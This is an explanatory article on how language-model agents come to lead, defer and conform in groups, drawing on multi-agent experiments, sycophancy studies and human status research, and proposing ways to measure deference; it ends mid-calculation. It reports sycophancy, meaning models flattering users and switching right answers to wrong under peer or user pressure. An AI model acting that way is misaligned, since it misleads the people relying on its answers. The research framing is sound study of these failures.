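# Leadership, Status and Deference Among Language-Model Agents

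## What leading and deferring mean among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, with instructions, tools and often messages from other agents. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, which share a chat, a message board or a folder of files and have to arrive at one plan or answer. Some agents may influence the result more than others. A designer sometimes puts one agent in charge, but the others sometimes follow an agent that nobody appointed. Researchers who study leadership, status and deference among agents try to find out which agent a group follows, why, and whether it is the right one to follow.

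Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe a team with no appointed leader. Five copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, had twelve hours to locate the hidden source of a groundwater contamination. They shared a forum, and each could submit an answer only once every two minutes. An answer consisted of nine numbers, such as the source's position, size and concentration, and an automatic judge scored it out of 100. About an hour and a half in, agent_4 posted a breakthrough. Eight minutes later agent_2 thanked it, fixed the settings everyone should hold constant and divided up the next round of the search. Agent_2 ran the team for the next five hours. It declared some directions closed for everyone, settled a dispute between two teammates with a single test, and set up a relay in which each teammate had a named step.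 Agent_3 posted that it was "accepting" its new slot. When agent_2 told agent_4, which had made the breakthrough, to hold its submissions, agent_4 answered "ACK", and its rate fell from 9.1 to 4.0 submissions per twenty minutes. The submissions recorded in the judge's log match what the teammates said they were doing.

This run is unusual. Wang and colleagues found that one agent gave most of the instructions from start to finish in only five of 707 forum runs with the same model. This team came fourth out of the ten teams of its size. But the run is a clear example of the puzzle, because no prompt had ranked agent_2 above the others. The others complied because of either the text they read or habits the model learned in training.

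### How agents exchange messages and keep memory

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), splits an agent into a model and a harness. The harness is the ordinary program code that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and calls it again. The model is a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, that takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a* without changing the model's parameters. The next call can therefore draw on the previous one only if the harness or a user puts the relevant text into the new prompt. That text has to fit into the context window, which is limited in size.

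A message from a peer is therefore just more text in the context window, but systems differ in how it gets there. In Wang and colleagues' forum, an agent had to run one command to list the titles of posts and another to open a post. It decided when to do either, so an order that nobody opened would have had no effect. Read receipts show that agent_3 opened a post assigning it a step. It announced the step about forty seconds later and had its result from the judge about three minutes after opening the post. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature that lets several copies of the company's coding agent work together, describes automatic delivery instead. Each agent has its own context window and a mailbox file, and the program passes new messages from that file to the agent. A new teammate receives the project's files and an opening prompt from the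 lead, but none of the lead's conversation.

Agents write notes to themselves to remember things for longer. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how this works in the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents share a group chat. After forty actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it and works from the shorter version, which tends to keep conclusions but omit the doubts attached to them. Reputations get into the file in the same way. One agent recorded in its memory that a colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues", although a human administrator had already confirmed that the technical fault was real.

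In Claude Code, a configuration file records formal rank by listing the team's members and marking one as the lead. Teammates can read this file, and nobody can transfer the leadership during the session. Teammates normally start with the lead's permission settings, which determine what they may do without asking a human.

A status order among agents can therefore exist only in the transcript, a memory file, a prompt or configuration file, the permissions on tools, or the trained habits of the model. Agent_2's authority was in the forum, so restarting the same five agents with an empty board would have erased it, though the same habits might well have produced another leader. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because an experimenter can delete the transcript, edit the memory or swap two names and run the group again. Permissions differ from the other places because an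 agent that lacks permission to merge code has to leave the merging to another agent, whatever the transcript contains. Its compliance therefore doesn't show that it respects anyone's judgement.

### Deference, conformity and two kinds of leader

*Deference* means moving one's answer or action toward another agent's because that agent holds it. It is hard to identify because it depends on the agent's reason for moving. During the groundwater run, agent_1 withdrew its own model of the problem and wrote that agent_2's had been right, but it did so because a test result had contradicted its model. Agent_3's acceptance of a slot in the relay is ambiguous too. Two agents that submit the same numbers waste a turn, so almost any division of labour is worth accepting, whoever proposes it. Agent_4's long wait is a more likely example of deference, since it gave up its own submissions because of what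 a teammate said.

*Conformity* means moving toward the majority position. An agent can conform without deferring to anyone in particular, and it can defer to one agent who disagrees with the majority. A *status cue* is anything that suggests an agent's views deserve weight, such as a title, a confident tone, speaking early, or the name of a well-known model. These cues may or may not reflect competence.

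A *peer* is another agent in the same group with no assigned power over the first. An *emergent leader* is an agent that others come to follow without anyone having given it authority, as with agent_2. A *lead agent*, or orchestrator, gets its power from the designer. Wang and colleagues built teams with a lead agent for comparison. One agent's prompt named it the central planner, its tools let it assign work, and the workers could not write to each other. The lead agent is named in the configuration, so only an emergent leader has to be identified from how the group behaves. Neither is necessarily the group's best performer. In the flat teams, on the two tasks where Wang and colleagues counted agreement, the agent with the top score at a given moment received 17.5 percent of the agreements with named teammates and 17.5 percent of the rejections.

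### A person's instruction and a peer's opinion

AI companies train models to follow instructions from the people they work for and to treat a peer agent's view only as information. The companies' rules separate the two by where a message appears in the input. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives every message a role, set by the application. Below the company's own rules, developers' instructions outrank users' instructions. Tool messages, the model's own earlier output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. But the user role also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Read literally, the document therefore gives a peer's remark the authority of a user's request if a developer pastes it into a user message as plain text, but no authority if a tool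 returns it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reaches a similar arrangement using the idea of a principal, someone whose instructions the model should give weight to. Who counts as a principal depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so an AI can be one. When one copy of Claude directs others, it has the role of an operator or user for them. Whatever they send back, including any instructions, is input for it to weigh. "Use the other method" is therefore an order when the directing copy sends it, but only a suggestion when one of the other copies sends it back. Claude Code also tells the receiving agent that a teammate's message came from another Claude session and not from the user, and no teammate can consent on the user's behalf.

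These documents describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. The slots matter when interpreting experiments on deference, because a study that puts the "peer's" answer in the user's turn may be measuring obedience to users.

### Agreeableness as a product of training

Models also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. This is well documented as *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The usual explanation is that models learn it from human preferences. Developers show people pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. People partly prefer to hear their own views. Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's beliefs were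 more likely to win in Anthropic's preference data, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises. The reward model can then learn that "agreement is good", as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) puts it, and further training against that reward strengthens the language model's tendency to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

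Models seem to learn a good part of their sycophancy from ordinary text and from the example conversations that developers use to teach them to answer at all, so human approval is probably not the whole cause, and perhaps not the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) at every major stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had afterward. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Even the raw models, trained on little more than text prediction, sided with the user's stated opinion 71 to 72 percent of the time. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier evidence on raw models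 conflicts, so the cause is not settled for larger systems.

One of those tests distinguishes two kinds of revision that the word "sycophancy" can cover. A *harmful revision* changes a right answer to a wrong one, and a *beneficial revision* changes a wrong answer to a right one. When a simulated user raised escalating objections, the finished models made harmful revisions at rates between 43 and 68 percent. These rates don't measure how readily a model gives way to a peer, which may depend on the slot in which the peer's message arrives.

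### Three explanations of deference

Social imitation is one possible explanation for why one agent follows another. Models learn from human writing, in which juniors defer to seniors and hesitant speakers defer to confident ones, and they may continue this pattern when a chat log resembles such a scene. If so, findings about human groups should apply fairly well to agents, including findings about cues that have nothing to do with the task.

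Another possible explanation is that agents respond to wording. Developers train models heavily to follow instructions, and a peer's post that reads "fire step four now" is phrased as one. Agents that seem to respect a leader may only be responding to imperatives, or to a line in the prompt about whose decision is final. Agent_2's posts fit this explanation because they were full of imperatives, but they also contained sensible plans.

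The most charitable explanation for deference is that agents are updating sensibly, since a peer may know better and its answer is therefore evidence. In another run on the groundwater task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new configuration within ten minutes of its post. The judge scores every submission, so they had good reason to copy a good one. For behaviour toward users, there is some evidence against this explanation. Atwell and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, used a Bayesian analysis to argue that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy.

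The three accounts come apart in two experiments that researchers can actually run.

| Explanation | Two agents swap titles, with their messages unchanged | A stronger peer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Social imitation | Deference moves with the title, even if the title is irrelevant to the task | The agent follows if the peer looks or sounds authoritative, and would follow a weak peer with the same cues |
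| Obeying wording | Deference moves only if the prompt attaches a power to the title, such as the final decision | The agent follows an order but not the same mistake offered as an opinion |
| Sensible updating | Deference moves only as far as the title predicts accuracy, and not at all if the agent has learned that titles are random | The agent often follows when it cannot check, and resists when it can |

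The last cell of the table is easy to misread, because harmful revisions alone do not prove servility. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an agent is right 60 percent of the time, its peer is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and it is the peer in 8 cases out of 11. An agent that knows nothing else should therefore switch every time they disagree, even though it will abandon a correct answer in 3 cases out of 11. A better test of servility is whether the agent still switches when it has strong evidence of its own, or when the peer is the weaker one.

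General agreeableness can confound both experiments. An agent that defers to everyone will also defer to the senior engineer, so the useful measure is how much more it defers to one title than to another.

The explanations are also compatible. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) had eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups share out points over ten rounds. The agents favoured their own group on the basis of the label alone, which looks like a habit from human text, since the label held no information about anyone. Yet favouritism fell to about zero when the agents were given a scripted history in which the groups treated each other equally, and turned negative when the history showed the opposite norm, in all fifteen models. An individual agent's reputation overrode the group's example when the model could keep track of that reputation. So the agents seem to have relied on the imported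 habit only until the transcript gave them more specific information. Because giving away points has no right or wrong answer, the task could not show whether agents also defer sensibly to a peer who knows more.

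## What research on human groups predicts

If agents imitate people, decades of research on small human groups should help predict which agents gain influence. Experimenters can rerun many of those studies on agents with few changes.

The most developed account of status in human groups is *expectation states theory*, which Joseph Berger and colleagues at Stanford built to explain why some members of a working group have more say than others. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch 1971, better known from its 1972 journal version) starts from about a dozen earlier studies. In one of them, Torrance found that in bomber crews, pilots influenced group decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. Pilots kept this advantage even when they were wrong, and even when the task was to make up a story about an ambiguous picture, which has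 nothing to do with flying.

### From a title to influence

The theory applies to groups whose members want the right answer and think it legitimate to take it from one another. It starts from a *status characteristic*, a property that people value more in one state than in another and from which they infer other abilities. Rank, education and occupation are examples. Influence then develops in four steps:

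1. Members notice that they differ on the characteristic.
2. They treat the difference as relevant to the task unless they already believe that it isn't. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof. Most people think that being a professor has no bearing on basketball, so a professor gets no extra credit on the court. On an unfamiliar task nobody holds such a belief, and the title counts.
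3. They expect better work from the member with the higher status.
4. They act on the expectation. They ask that member's opinion more often and receive it more warmly. The member offers more suggestions and gives way less in a disagreement.

Mistaken expectations about a group member can survive because they affect how people judge that member's work. Sherif, White and Harvey (1955) found in *Status in experimentally produced groups* that members' estimates of each other's performance on an unstructured task depended partly on each person's standing in the group.

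To test the theory, Berger and colleagues recruited 180 Air Force staff sergeants and told each one that an unseen partner was either an airman third class, who ranks below a sergeant, or a captain. In fact, all the partners were sergeants. The partner supposedly came from a distant unit, so that no sergeant would worry about disobeying a superior. On every trial, the sergeant saw a large rectangle made of small black and white ones and judged which colour covered more area. The areas were so close that people chose white about half the time. The sergeant then saw the partner's choice as a light on a console and made a final choice. The experimenters controlled the lights, so they could make the partner appear to disagree on any trial.

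Some sergeants learned only their partner's rank. Others also learned that the higher-ranking member of the pair had scored better on an Army classification test, and some of this second group were also told that the test predicted skill at judging rectangles. The table shows the share of trials on which sergeants abandoned their first choice.

| What the sergeant knew | Partner an "airman" | Partner a "captain" | Difference |
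|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | 19% | 25% | 6 points |
| Rank and test scores | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| Rank, scores and the scores' relevance | 12% | 26% | 14 points |

Rank mattered in the predicted direction every time, but rank alone had a small effect. Using the reported standard deviations, the six-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, while the 14-point difference is about four. An experiment by Moore, described by Berger and colleagues, better supports the burden of proof. Moore told 85 junior-college students that their partner attended either Stanford or a local high school. The students deferred more to the supposed Stanford student, and the effect was about the same whether or not Moore had told them that Stanford students did better at the task.

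The added information about test scores hardly changed how often sergeants yielded to captains, but it made sergeants less willing to yield to airmen. An experimenter therefore has reason to record how often both the junior and the senior agent give way, because recording only the junior agent could miss a status effect that shows up mostly in the senior one.

Later experiments found conditions that weaken the effect. Cohen, Kiker and Kruse told white junior-college students that their partner was black, or that the partner attended Stanford. Adding that the partner was the same age as the participant reduced the effect of race or school, although age had no bearing on the task. When people knew of two relevant characteristics with opposite implications, they combined them and ended up somewhere in between. Agents in one team often run on the same model. If the theory carries over to agents,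 telling them this in the prompt should weaken the effect of any titles assigned there.

### Majorities and a single ally

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested the influence of a majority without differences in rank. A participant sat among several strangers, all of them Asch's assistants, and said aloud which of three lines matched a given line in length. People who did this alone almost never made a mistake. On selected trials, the assistants all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that participants went along with them on 36.8 percent of these trials, though about a quarter of participants never did. When one assistant gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors.

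Deutsch and Gerard attributed such results to *normative influence*, the pressure to fit in, as opposed to *informational influence*, in which people treat others' answers as evidence. They also found that people resisted the group much better if they had made their own judgement before hearing the others, especially if they had done so publicly. An agent's earlier answer usually stays in its context window, so committing early may also help agents resist the group, even if they feel no embarrassment about changing their minds.

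Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. This complicates informational influence for agents, whereas a participant in Asch's experiments could treat seven strangers' answers about a line as more or less separate observations. An agent that defers to copies of itself as readily as it would to independent judges is conforming too much, even if it is only trying to be right.

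### Talking a lot, talking first and sounding sure

People also gain influence by behaving as competent people do. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, found that fellow group members, outside observers and research staff all rated people with assertive, forceful personalities as more competent, even after the analysis controlled for actual ability. According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, students in the study spent 45 minutes planning a business and then rated each other. They judged the most frequent talkers to be the smartest, even when those talkers had given more wrong answers than quieter members in a separate session of mathematics problems. Anderson said in an interview, quoted in Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, that the most dominant quarter gave answers 63 percent of the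 time and the least dominant quarter 36 percent, though the two groups were equally competent.

The *babble hypothesis* holds that how much a person says, rather than the quality of what they say, determines who emerges as leader. Earlier experiments had often restricted what participants could say, while more natural studies had not always accounted for participants' traits. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* and found that speaking time still predicted who became leader after they controlled for intelligence, personality and gender. That supports an effect of quantity, but quality may well matter too. *Signaling with babble?*, a follow-up with a different group task, adds that gender differences in who becomes leader may arise partly from how listeners interpret speech, as well as from how much each person talks. Among agents,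 the same long post might likewise have more influence under one name than under another.

People who speak first also seem to have more influence. *Speaking order predicts memory conformity after accounting for exposure to misinformation* (Hewitt, Kane and Garry, 2013) pooled five experiments with 400 people. Two partners watched what they thought was the same film, but their versions differed in eight details, such as whether a man stole a wallet or put it back. The partners discussed some of these details and later took a memory test alone. People who had heard a wrong detail from their partner reported it as their own memory 57 percent of the time if they had spoken second about it, and 31 percent if they had spoken first. First speakers did not have better memories, and in four of the five experiments they were no more confident. However, the partners had settled the speaking order themselves,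 so something else about first speakers could explain the difference. With agents, an experimenter can rule this out by assigning the order at random.

Confidence is a reasonable cue when more confident people are right more often, and listeners seem to check this when they can. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in a mock trial. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned of an error. They then preferred a witness who had made the same error but had been less sure about it. The advantage of assertive speech also depends on how much coordination the work needs. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, cites a finding by Fragale that assertive speakers gain more status than tentative ones in groups that need little coordination, and less in groups that need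 a lot. Agents debating one answer resemble the first kind of group and agents sharing a codebase resemble the second, so findings about confidence in one setting may not apply well to the other.

### Fear, respect and formal power

People can gain influence by being feared as well as by being thought competent. Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, compare *dominance*, the use of force and intimidation to cause fear, with *prestige*, the respect people earn by sharing expertise. They had strangers complete a group task and rate each other. Both strategies made people seem more influential to group members and outside observers, and both increased those people's measured effect on what others did. Dominant people gained this influence even though the others did not much like them.

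An older classification divides the sources of power more finely. John French and Bertram Raven, in *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), named five:

- *Reward power* comes from being able to give people what they want.
- *Coercive power* comes from being able to punish them.
- *Legitimate power* comes from a role that others accept as giving the right to decide.
- *Expert power* comes from their belief that the person knows more.
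- *Referent power* comes from their wish to resemble or belong with the person.

Dominance relies mainly on coercion, while prestige relies on expertise and, to some extent, on the wish to belong. Raven later added informational power, which lies in the content of a message and would work just as well if someone else delivered it. The test result that changed agent_1's mind in the groundwater run had this kind of power.

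Agent_2's lead over the rest of that team is harder to classify. It could not punish anyone, and agent_4 had at least as good a claim to prestige. The others may have treated agent_2's commanding manner as legitimate power. A designated lead agent has legitimate power from the start, and may also have something close to reward and coercive power if its tools let it reassign a worker or shut one down.

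### Equal weight for unequal partners

The findings so far suggest that people defer too readily to the wrong person. They also defer too little to a partner who is better than they are. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, tested pairs of men in Denmark, Iran and China. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*, the partners saw two pictures of six circles and each decided separately which picture contained a slightly darker circle. They did this 256 times. When they disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and made the final decision. The researchers compared the weight each person gave to his partner's opinion with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. People weighted the two opinions almost equally, whatever the real difference in skill. Neither explicit feedback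 about that difference nor money for accuracy removed the bias.

A pair loses little accuracy by weighting its members' judgments equally if they are about equally good. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people discussed a faint visual signal. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member, but very unequal pairs did not. The proposed explanation is that people communicate a single quantity, the strength of their impression divided by its noise, which amounts to their confidence, and the listener cannot separate the two parts. If the partners add their confidence, the pair's sensitivity is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' individual sensitivities, meaning how reliably each detects the signal. Two equal partners gain about 41 percent over working alone.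 If the weaker partner has less than about 41 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the stronger partner alone. A pair that knew how reliable each member was could reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never worse than its better member.

The review *Making better decisions in groups* reports that members of small groups come to match each other's outward confidence, which hides differences in ability. It suggests that people may treat partners as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for hard decisions.

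The equality bias is consistent with the status experiments. Mahmoodi's partners had only a record of who had been right, while Berger's sergeants had a title to go on and responded to it modestly. Even those who believed that a captain had beaten them on a relevant test gave way on only 26 percent of trials. When the choice is close to a coin toss, someone who fully trusted that information should have given way far more often. People seem to respond to visible signs of rank even when these mean little, and to respond too weakly to good evidence of skill. Agents could do the same, and an experiment would need to vary both titles and track records to detect both tendencies.

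### How far the analogy holds

Much of what makes people defer is missing for an agent, which has no career to protect and no body to hurt. A captain can damage a sergeant's prospects, and most people find it unpleasant to contradict a room full of strangers. If agents update sensibly, threats and social pressure should have little effect on them unless the sender can actually interfere with their work. If agents imitate people, these cues may work anyway, because the text they learned from describes many people who faced real consequences. An empty threat from a peer is a good way to test which is true, because it contains no information about the correct answer and the peer cannot carry it out.

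Another difference is that people in a meeting speak one at a time, so whoever speaks longest leaves less time for everyone else. Agents on a forum can all post at once, and a long post takes no time from the others until they open it. The human finding on speaking time may therefore carry over better to systems that deliver every message automatically.

A harder problem is that the models' training text includes the experiments themselves. Asch's line-judgement experiment appears in many textbooks, and Berger's theory has a large literature. When a test resembles Asch's, a model may reproduce the conformity described in that text, or it may refuse to conform because the text usually draws the lesson that people should resist group pressure. Unlike a general habit of deference, either reaction would reveal little about how the model behaves in a real workspace.

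Changing an experiment's materials only partly helps to show whether a model is recalling the study or behaving as it usually would. Barkett, who adapted Berger's experiment for language models, replaced the rectangles with film reviews, but a model could still recognise the general design. Experimenters can check for this by asking a separate copy of the model to name the study behind a prompt and predict its result. They can then disguise the task further, for instance with invented ranks, until the copy no longer recognises the study, and see whether the behaviour persists. Obscure findings are also more informative than famous ones. Asch's work appears in far more texts than the finding that being the same age as a partner weakens the effect of the partner's school, so a model that shows this second pattern with new labels is less likely to be reproducing it from training data.

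The table turns the human findings into predictions for agents, with results that would count against each.

| Finding in people | Prediction for agents | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank matters even on unrelated tasks | Agents give way more to a higher title that has no bearing on the task | The title matters only if the prompt ties it to skill or to a right to decide |
| Shared characteristics weaken rank | Telling agents that they run on the same model narrows the gap between titles | The gap stays the same |
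| One ally protects a dissenter | One agreeing peer reduces conformity more than removing one opponent does | Both changes have the same effect |
| Early and frequent speakers gain influence | Earlier or longer messages win more deference when the evidence in them is the same | Order and length make no difference |
| Dominance works as well as prestige | An empty threat from a peer increases compliance | Agents respond only to proven skill or real powers |
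| People weight unequal partners too equally | Agents underuse a peer's track record, even when they can see it | Their weights follow the peer's accuracy |

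## Measuring who follows whom

To check any of these predictions, an experimenter has to know what each agent believed before it heard from the others. Otherwise an agent that gave way looks just like one that agreed from the start. Most experiments use some version of this procedure:

1. Ask each agent the question separately and save its answer.
2. Show the agents each other's answers, or let them talk.
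3. Ask each agent separately again and save the new answer.
4. Repeat the run with one cue swapped, such as the agents' titles, and keep everything else the same.

An agent's title is not the reason it prevails if it prevails under either title. Barkett had two models each rate how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each model then learned its partner's credentials, saw both ratings, and kept or revised its own. A revision counted as deference if it moved the rating more than 0.01 toward the partner's first rating.

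An agent's *deference rate* is the share of disagreements in which it moves toward the other agent's position. Barkett instead divided by all trials, which gives a lower figure if the partners start with the same rating in some of them. *Deference asymmetry* is the difference between two agents' deference rates toward each other. When both agents ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, the "junior trainee" deferred in 59 percent of trials and the "senior expert" in 24 percent, an asymmetry of 35 percentage points. With equal titles, the two deferred in 44 and 42 percent of trials. The titles therefore made the junior agent defer more and the senior one defer less, by similar amounts, which can't be seen from the asymmetry alone.

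Even the 42 to 44 percent may not be deference. If a model ignored its partner and rated the review afresh, and if its first rating, its partner's rating and its second rating were independent draws from the same range, it would still seem to defer in two-thirds of disagreements. This is because the second rating falls on the partner's side of the first unless the first lies between the other two, which happens one time in three. Real models can see their first rating and often stick to it, so chance probably contributes less than that. We can't tell how much less from this experiment, because all six of Barkett's conditions included a partner. A control run would measure it by hiding the partner's rating and counting how often the model moves toward it anyway.

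### Harmful and beneficial revision

A deference rate also doesn't show whether following the other agent was a good idea. If the questions have known answers, an experimenter can calculate a *harmful revision rate*, the share of initially right answers that the agent changes to wrong ones, and a *beneficial revision rate*, the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. The denominators differ, so subtracting one rate from the other is misleading. For example, an agent that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 loses eight of them at a harmful revision rate of 10 percent and gains only six at a beneficial revision rate of 30 percent, so listening to its peers makes it slightly less accurate.

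Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both rates in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then read one-line answers without reasons from six simulated peers and answered again. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong answer. Harmful revision rose from 15.6 percent in the mixed condition to 62.9 percent when all six peers were wrong. Beneficial revision rose less, from 32.7 percent in the mixed condition to 51.5 percent when all six were right.

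The title's claim rests on these two increases, which depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The baseline was the mixed condition, where the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, so models already had help keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 55.6 percent of its mistakes there and 98.2 percent with unanimous peers, so its correction rate could hardly have risen further. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, with beneficial revision rising 15.5 points and harmful revision 9.6 points. The paper also notes that questions a model first got wrong are probably harder, which limits how much bare answers can help.

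Another part of the experiment shows how easily a swap can change two cues at once. Qu and colleagues gave between one and five of the six peers a title such as "team leader" and had the untitled peers give the opposing answer. Increasing the number of titled peers from one to five raised the rate at which models moved toward their answer by about 30 points when it was right and 28 points when it was wrong. But each new title also moved a peer to that side, from one against five to five against one, so the increase could be due entirely to the number of peers giving that answer. The mixed condition allowed a cleaner comparison, because one peer either had a title or did not. There, the title raised harmful revision by only five points.

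Reporting both rates matters most when testing a remedy. Asking the models to think step by step cut harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers from 63.9 to 36.5 percent, but it also cut beneficial revision under unanimous right peers from 52.7 to 32.5 percent. The prompt seems to have made the models stick to their answers more than it helped them tell good advice from bad. Neither rate counts moves from one wrong answer to another, which also show influence. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 56.8 percent of the cases where their initial answer was wrong.

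### Agents that would have changed anyway

Models change some of their answers when they are simply asked again, so Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, compared peer pressure with several controls. They used six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and the same pool of questions. In all but the first two rows of the table, the model saw the same answer asserted six times, and only the supposed source varied.

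| What the model saw before answering again | Harmful revision when the asserted answer was wrong | Beneficial revision when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| The answer, with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| The answer from named peers in conversational wording | 66.8% | 63.4% |
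| The answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Compared with the plain request, named peers raised harmful revision by 56.5 points and beneficial revision by 55.8, so the earlier experiment's gap between misleading and correcting almost disappeared. The two experiments also differ in other ways, since the later one used the wrong option that each model found most plausible. Still, the earlier result is best read as a comparison with a particular mixed group, not as a general fact about models.

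Most of the effect in the table remained when no speaker was given. If deference means moving toward an answer because a particular agent holds it, only the increase over the row with no speaker counts as deference. That increase is 13 points for the expert panel and roughly zero for named peers. Hu and Qu recommend reporting the rate after a plain request, the rate with no speaker, the rate with a speaker, and the difference between the last two. A bare assertion in a prompt may still read as a statement of fact, so the row with no speaker is not free of authority. When Hu and Qu introduced the same lines as an unrelated random string, two of the models made harmful revisions in 52 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent when the lines had no introduction.

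Other experiments use controls suited to their tasks. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent makes an estimate for an audit and then receives a message calling the estimate too high or too low. One control message only thanks the agent and asks it to confirm or revise its figure. To test whether an inducement from a superior matters, the experimenters replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about a team meeting moved to Thursday. Pushing in both directions also helps distinguish deference from ordinary drift, because only deference should reverse with the message. For agents that converse freely, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses baseline runs in which nobody tells the first agent to influence the second, to measure how far the second agent's plans drift without deliberate pressure.

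An experimenter can also keep a text the same and change only who is said to have written it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels on a model's own previous response and a peer's opposing response. In three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, labelling a response as the model's own raised the odds that the model would choose the answer it argued for by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference. A model can therefore look stubborn partly because the prompt marks one answer as its own.

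A model's answer can also change through random variation. A model that chooses one of two words 60 percent of the time will contradict itself in 48 percent of paired trials without outside influence. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) accounted for this by asking each question 100 times alone and 100 times with reported answers from other participants. They define the *conformity shift* as the share of trials in which the model chose the participants' answer after being shown it, minus the share in which it chose that answer when asked alone.

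One experiment asked six frontier models of autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a gap in a sentence after reading which word other participants favoured. When the participants favoured a word that the model sometimes chose anyway, its answers shifted towards that word by an average of 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was about zero when the word would have given the sentence a very different meaning. Strong current models still respond to reported opinions, at least when several answers are acceptable. The experiment had no version without participants, so they may account for only part of these shifts.

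### Influence over several rounds

In a debate that lasts several rounds, all the agents may move at once, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects on each other. Many researchers use the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how opinions change in human groups. It treats a belief as a number, such as the probability an agent gives to one answer. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, write the next belief of agent *i* as

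*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)].

*s*ᵢ is the agent's starting belief, and γᵢ is its *stubbornness*, the weight it keeps giving to that belief. αᵢ sets how the remaining weight is split between its current belief *b*ᵢ(*t*) and its peers' beliefs. Each *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of the peers' weight that goes to peer *j*, and these shares add up to 1.

If every agent is at least slightly stubborn, repeated updates approach an equilibrium, where another round changes nothing. Each update is a weighted average, so each final belief is a weighted average of the starting beliefs. In matrix form, the equilibrium is *B*\* = (*I* − *H*)⁻¹Γ*S*. The rows of *S* are the starting beliefs, Γ has the stubbornness values on its diagonal, and *H* contains the weights on current beliefs. Entry (*i*, *j*) of (*I* − *H*)⁻¹Γ is the share of agent *i*'s final belief that comes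 from agent *j*'s starting belief. The average of column *j* is agent *j*'s *influence weight*, its share of the group's average final belief.

Take three agents that weight their peers equally and give no separate weight to their current belief, so every α is 0. Agent A is certain of an answer, so it starts at 1, and its stubbornness is 0.8. Agents B and C start at 0 with stubbornness 0.1. B and C stay equal throughout, so at equilibrium

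*a* = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *b*

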